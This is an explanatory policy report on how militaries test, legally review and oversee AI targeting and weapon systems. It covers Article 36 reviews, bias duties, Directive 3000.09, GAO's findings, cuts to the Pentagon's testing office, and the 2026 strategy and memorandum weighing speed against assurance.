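Retesting, failure logs and random checks take time, and an army at war will tend to drop them if nobody requires them. The law of war requires care in choosing targets, but no treaty provision or customary rule mentions bias or training data. Military rules are more specific about testing, but a defence ministry can usually change or waive its own rules.

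### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under Defense Department policy. States rarely publish the results of their reviews.

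A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The review can end in approval, rejection, or approval with conditions on use.

The second question is mostly about how widely shots scatter when the weapon is a rocket, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets it is also about recognition errors, so the legal answer depends on test data. The invented desert detector had a false alarm rate of 2% in the desert and 10% in the snowy town. A reviewer who saw both figures could approve the weapon for the desert and forbid its use in the town, making the operating envelope a legal limit, while a reviewer who saw only the desert figure would have no reason to restrict it. Article 36 sets no maximum false alarm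 rate, so the reviewer has to decide what rate is acceptable.

If retraining changes how a model behaves, the earlier legal review no longer describes the weapon the army uses, and the approval based on it is out of date. But repeating the full review after every monthly update would overwhelm most legal offices.

### How SIPRI gets from precautions to tests for bias

The duties to verify targets and to take constant care apply whether or not a weapon is new. SIPRI derives duties about bias from them in four steps:

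1. The duty to take precautions is not limited to the moment of attack. It also covers planning and preparation.
2. States must carry it out with due diligence, which arguably extends to how they design a system. Collecting training data only from Western media outlets, for example, could fall short.
3. A breach needs no intent. Neglecting reasonable steps against a bias that the army could have foreseen may be enough.
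4. States should therefore look for bias before they field a system, and users should check its recommendations against other sources.

For the fourth step, SIPRI suggests using weapons reviews to compare a system's outputs across demographic groups, and perhaps requiring training data from several settings. In its analysis, an officer who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or further verifying the target breaches the duty to take precautions rather than the principle of distinction.

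Most of the experts SIPRI consulted also wanted to keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas. They would allow the weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not buildings that are military only because of how people use them.

The second step is the weakest, because states and lawyers disagree about what due diligence requires. SIPRI leaves open whether specific measures against bias are legally required or only good practice. Bruun and Bo argue that they may be legally required, because the law obliges armies to take active steps to minimise harm to civilians.

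The meaning of "feasible" is also in dispute. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide can't check as much as a staff that has planned a strike for weeks, and the law allows for that. But an army that adopts software to strike 1,000 targets a day has itself created part of the time pressure. If it could then cite lack of time as a reason to check less, faster software would weaken the duty to verify. SIPRI holds that the speed and scale of a system's output must not remove the conditions users need to check it, which would mean that an army unable to verify 1,000 targets a day should strike fewer.

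Some experts hold that the principle of distinction requires assessing each target individually, which would rule out very general target profiles, such as armed men moving in a group. Others believe the law gives armies broad discretion in writing such profiles. SIPRI holds that this discretion does not extend to criteria that are unreasonable and produce foreseeable, systematic errors.

The other dispute is over "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The law of war clearly forbids it in the treatment of people in an army's power, such as prisoners. It is unsettled whether the ban extends to targeting. If it does, a system that consistently overlooks one minority when counting civilians could be unlawful for discrimination as well as for distorting the proportionality assessment.

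### Whether decision-support software needs a review

Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Such software should arguably still be reviewed under Article 36, which covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. Software that proposes most of an army's targets influences who is attacked at least as much as the choice of missile does, and a flaw in it affects every weapon the army aims with its help.

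The argument against reviewing targeting software is that armies have long used maps, databases and intelligence reports to choose targets without submitting each to a weapons review. The software causes harm only when a person acts on its output, and that person already has a duty to verify the target. A rule covering every tool used in targeting would also cover the spreadsheet that holds the target list.

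How the software is used seems a better test of whether to review it like a weapon than what it is called. If officers spend an hour on each recommendation and consult other sources, the software is one input among several. If they approve a recommendation in 20 seconds, as one officer described doing with Lavender, its output largely determines the attack, and the argument for reviewing it like a weapon is strong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle the question by treating the "kill chain", the software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, but the United States would have to rewrite its definitions.

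SIPRI recommends checking for bias during weapons reviews but does not settle which software must be reviewed. A state can avoid that legal question by making the same checks when it buys a system, and SIPRI advises procurement teams to recruit people who know how bias arises. These checks depend on what the supplier discloses. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. It is unclear how many states would insist on such access, particularly now that private companies build the large models that many military systems rely on.

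### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

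That decision does not ensure that the text will address bias. States had often raised bias in the earlier talks, but SIPRI found that it did not reach the outcome documents. Ireland has asked for any future framework to include positive obligations on bias. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, even a strong text might leave out decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, which armies already use on a large scale.

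### Rules in the United States, Britain and NATO

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, last revised the directive in January 2023. According to the department's official summary, the main conditions are that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon must have shown that it performs reliably "under realistic conditions".

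The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sets unusually strict requirements for dealing with changed conditions. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or request operator input. Developers must retest critical safety features after software changes. An approved weapon may also need new approval from senior officials if its operating environment, its targets or the enemy's countermeasures change substantially.

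Some weapons are exempt from that senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Many air-defence batteries, such as the Patriots that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, would be exempt, but they must still meet the testing requirements. The directive largely does not cover software that only recommends targets.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Pentagon follows these rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

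Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and covers all military AI, not only weapons. The reliability principle requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing a system's performance, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new context. The bias principle requires those responsible to act against unintended bias when they first introduce a system and when they redeploy it. Redeployment would include using a model trained on Ukrainian battlefield frames to guard a British base.

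Under NATO's AI strategy of October 2021, each application should have an explicit, well-defined use case, and members should test its safety and robustness within that use case throughout its life. Members also commit to taking active steps against bias in data. A use case for a vehicle detector can specify the conditions in which it is meant to operate. Writing one for a general-purpose language model is much harder, and testing only within the use case would not show how the model responds when an officer asks it something else.

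All three frameworks require testing to continue after a system enters service. None gives a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of trials or a list of conditions to test, so two offices could both comply while doing very different amounts of testing.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

The Pentagon calls its wider principles for AI "Responsible AI". A 2022 plan set out 64 tasks for applying them and assigned most of them to the individual services and agencies. GAO examined the results in its October 2026 report. It surveyed ten of these components, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI use each.

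EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents to the survey said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI principles. However, nine components had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

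No respondent said that there would be no monitoring, and "did not know" does not mean "no". But the person answering for a system should know who will monitor its outputs, because developers have to record inputs and versions from the first day to trace errors later. The answers on risk are harder to interpret, because an office that had looked for risks and found none would give the same answer as one that had not looked.

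GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, three such answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the department's current AI strategy, so it can't show what that strategy changed.

GAO's findings about the central office don't depend on the survey. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, and three were filled as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reported this in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven during the current restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

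The council through which components share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which cites the report, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Testers need this information to work out which conditions are new to a model.

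The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the office's staffing. GAO lists both as open.

### Cuts at the independent testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

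GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects in June 2026. The table uses its figures as Military Times reported them.

| | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, rising to 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The order removed 96 posts, of which about 20 were already vacant. The workload per post nearly doubled, even though the list of programmes under the office's oversight had shrunk by a third. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers, but others left because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight. GAO also found that halting a support contract disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. The office closed two directorates, one of which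 had handled emerging technologies.

Another gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips several of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on this route. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require.

GAO identified a risk but did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden defect. Its figures cover all weapons and do not separate out those that use AI. The testing office was slow to address AI even when it was fully staffed. In 2023 it still had no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI, so restoring the lost posts would not be enough to produce good tests.

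### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued its current AI strategy on 9 January. The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Three of its instructions affect testing.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to fast fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, so it cannot waive operational tests that Congress has written into law. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so on its face the board could waive much of it. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, also supervises the AI office in charge of both fast adoption and Responsible AI.

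The AI office must arrange deliveries so that the newest commercial models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet this target becomes a main criterion in buying them. The target allows testing during the 30 days, but rules out slow tests such as a trial across several seasons.

Managers will measure projects mainly by how quickly they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect the mission, and these measures will largely decide future funding. Error rate is not one of the measures, although a broad reading of "mission impact" could include it. A project that delays deployment to investigate false alarms will score worse on speed and may gain nothing on the other measures.

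The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Suppliers then cannot set their own limits, so any limits stricter than the law must come from the department. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in early 2026.

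### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, gives more weight to testing than the strategy does. It makes "assurance" one of four aims and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That definition is stricter than NATO's use cases and matches Lohn's argument that testers should measure how a system performs in conditions it was not built for.

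The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. It also asks for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help keep test results valid, because a supplier could otherwise replace a tested model with an untested one.

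Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. That is true of assurance as a whole, though the memorandum does assign the test methods to the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline for deploying models to the memorandum, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The memorandum's public text contains no such deadline, only an order to revise procurement so that agencies can adopt the most advanced models quickly.

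The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must now review it every year. No revised text appears to be public. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving software that recommends targets, and whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops.

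### The case for speed

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay carries its own risks. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes slow testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the war with Iran was proving the power of AI, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

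If AI guidance really lets most Ukrainian drones hit their targets, instead of one or two in ten, more lives and equipment are lost each month without it. The evidence from Iran is much weaker. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days show that the software helped staff work quickly, but not how many of the targets were correct. The Pentagon has published no assessment of how many were.

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a month and picks the wrong target in 3% of them. A new tool will probably cut this to 2%, but there is a chance q that it has a hidden flaw and raises it to 6%. A month of testing would reveal which. Fielding the tool at once saves 10 mistakes in that month if it is good. If it is flawed, it adds 30 mistakes a month until someone notices. With m months before anyone notices, fielding at once is better on average only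 if

10(1 − q) > 30mq.

If the army notices a flaw within one month, the tool is worth fielding untested as long as q is below 25%. If noticing takes six months, q has to be below about 5%. The case for speed is strongest where monitoring is good, so it is more worrying that three respondents did not know about monitoring. A real test would also miss some flaws, so waiting a month for it would be less valuable.

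Supporters have good evidence that the rules are outdated. The National Academies found in 2023 that the usual sequence of tests did not suit models that developers keep retraining. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the current approach, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. Some can be removed without reducing testing. For example, one office can accept another's security approval of the same software instead of repeating it. But waiving a test that suits AI badly leaves a gap in testing unless someone writes a better one.

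An army can also learn things from use in the field that no test would reveal. The strategy calls for feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Ukraine's developers come closest to this, though they learn mostly about military vehicles at the front. An army learns about its mistakes involving civilians only if it investigates strikes afterwards and tells the developers what it found. The American record on sharing such lessons is poor. Officials from four components told GAO that during the council's long pause they had encountered problems that collaboration would have helped solve.

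Rules meant to speed up AI projects have not always done so. The department set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August had made no statement about the projects' status. By then the board had had about half a year to remove barriers, so testing rules were probably not the only cause of the delay.

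### The case for assurance

The main argument for testing first is that some failures do too much harm to be discovered in use. Gallego warns that a single friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to restrict American access to bases or airspace. Gallego adds that an opponent who knows this would have a reason to provoke such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon fielded in haste. The Patriot cases show that automated weapons can kill allied crews when conditions differ from those their designers expected. Deliberate provocation is plausible because opponents already use decoys and camouflage, but no public case supports it.

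Too much trust in untested software looks like a greater danger than slow adoption, and a better reason for testing. Maven's users doubled to more than 100,000 in 2026, although no recent accuracy figure seems to be public. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much. The evidence so far is therefore at odds with a claim that advocates of assurance often make, that testing speeds up adoption because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. The argument appears in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, and Kane and Chaudhry repeat it.

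Formal safeguards also have a mixed record. Target vetting might have caught the old data before the Minab strike, but officers were allowed to skip it. Supporters of speed are right to be suspicious of reviews that check documents without measuring performance, because these may only add delay.

Much of the dispute over time is about staffing. Suppose experts spend 20 minutes judging each of 3,000 long answers from every new language model. That takes 1,000 hours per model, which seven people could finish within the 30-day target. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier releases four models a year, judging their answers would take 32,000 hours a year, or about 18 people working full time. That is a small team for a department of three million people, but it is six times the number who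 held Responsible AI posts in February 2026.
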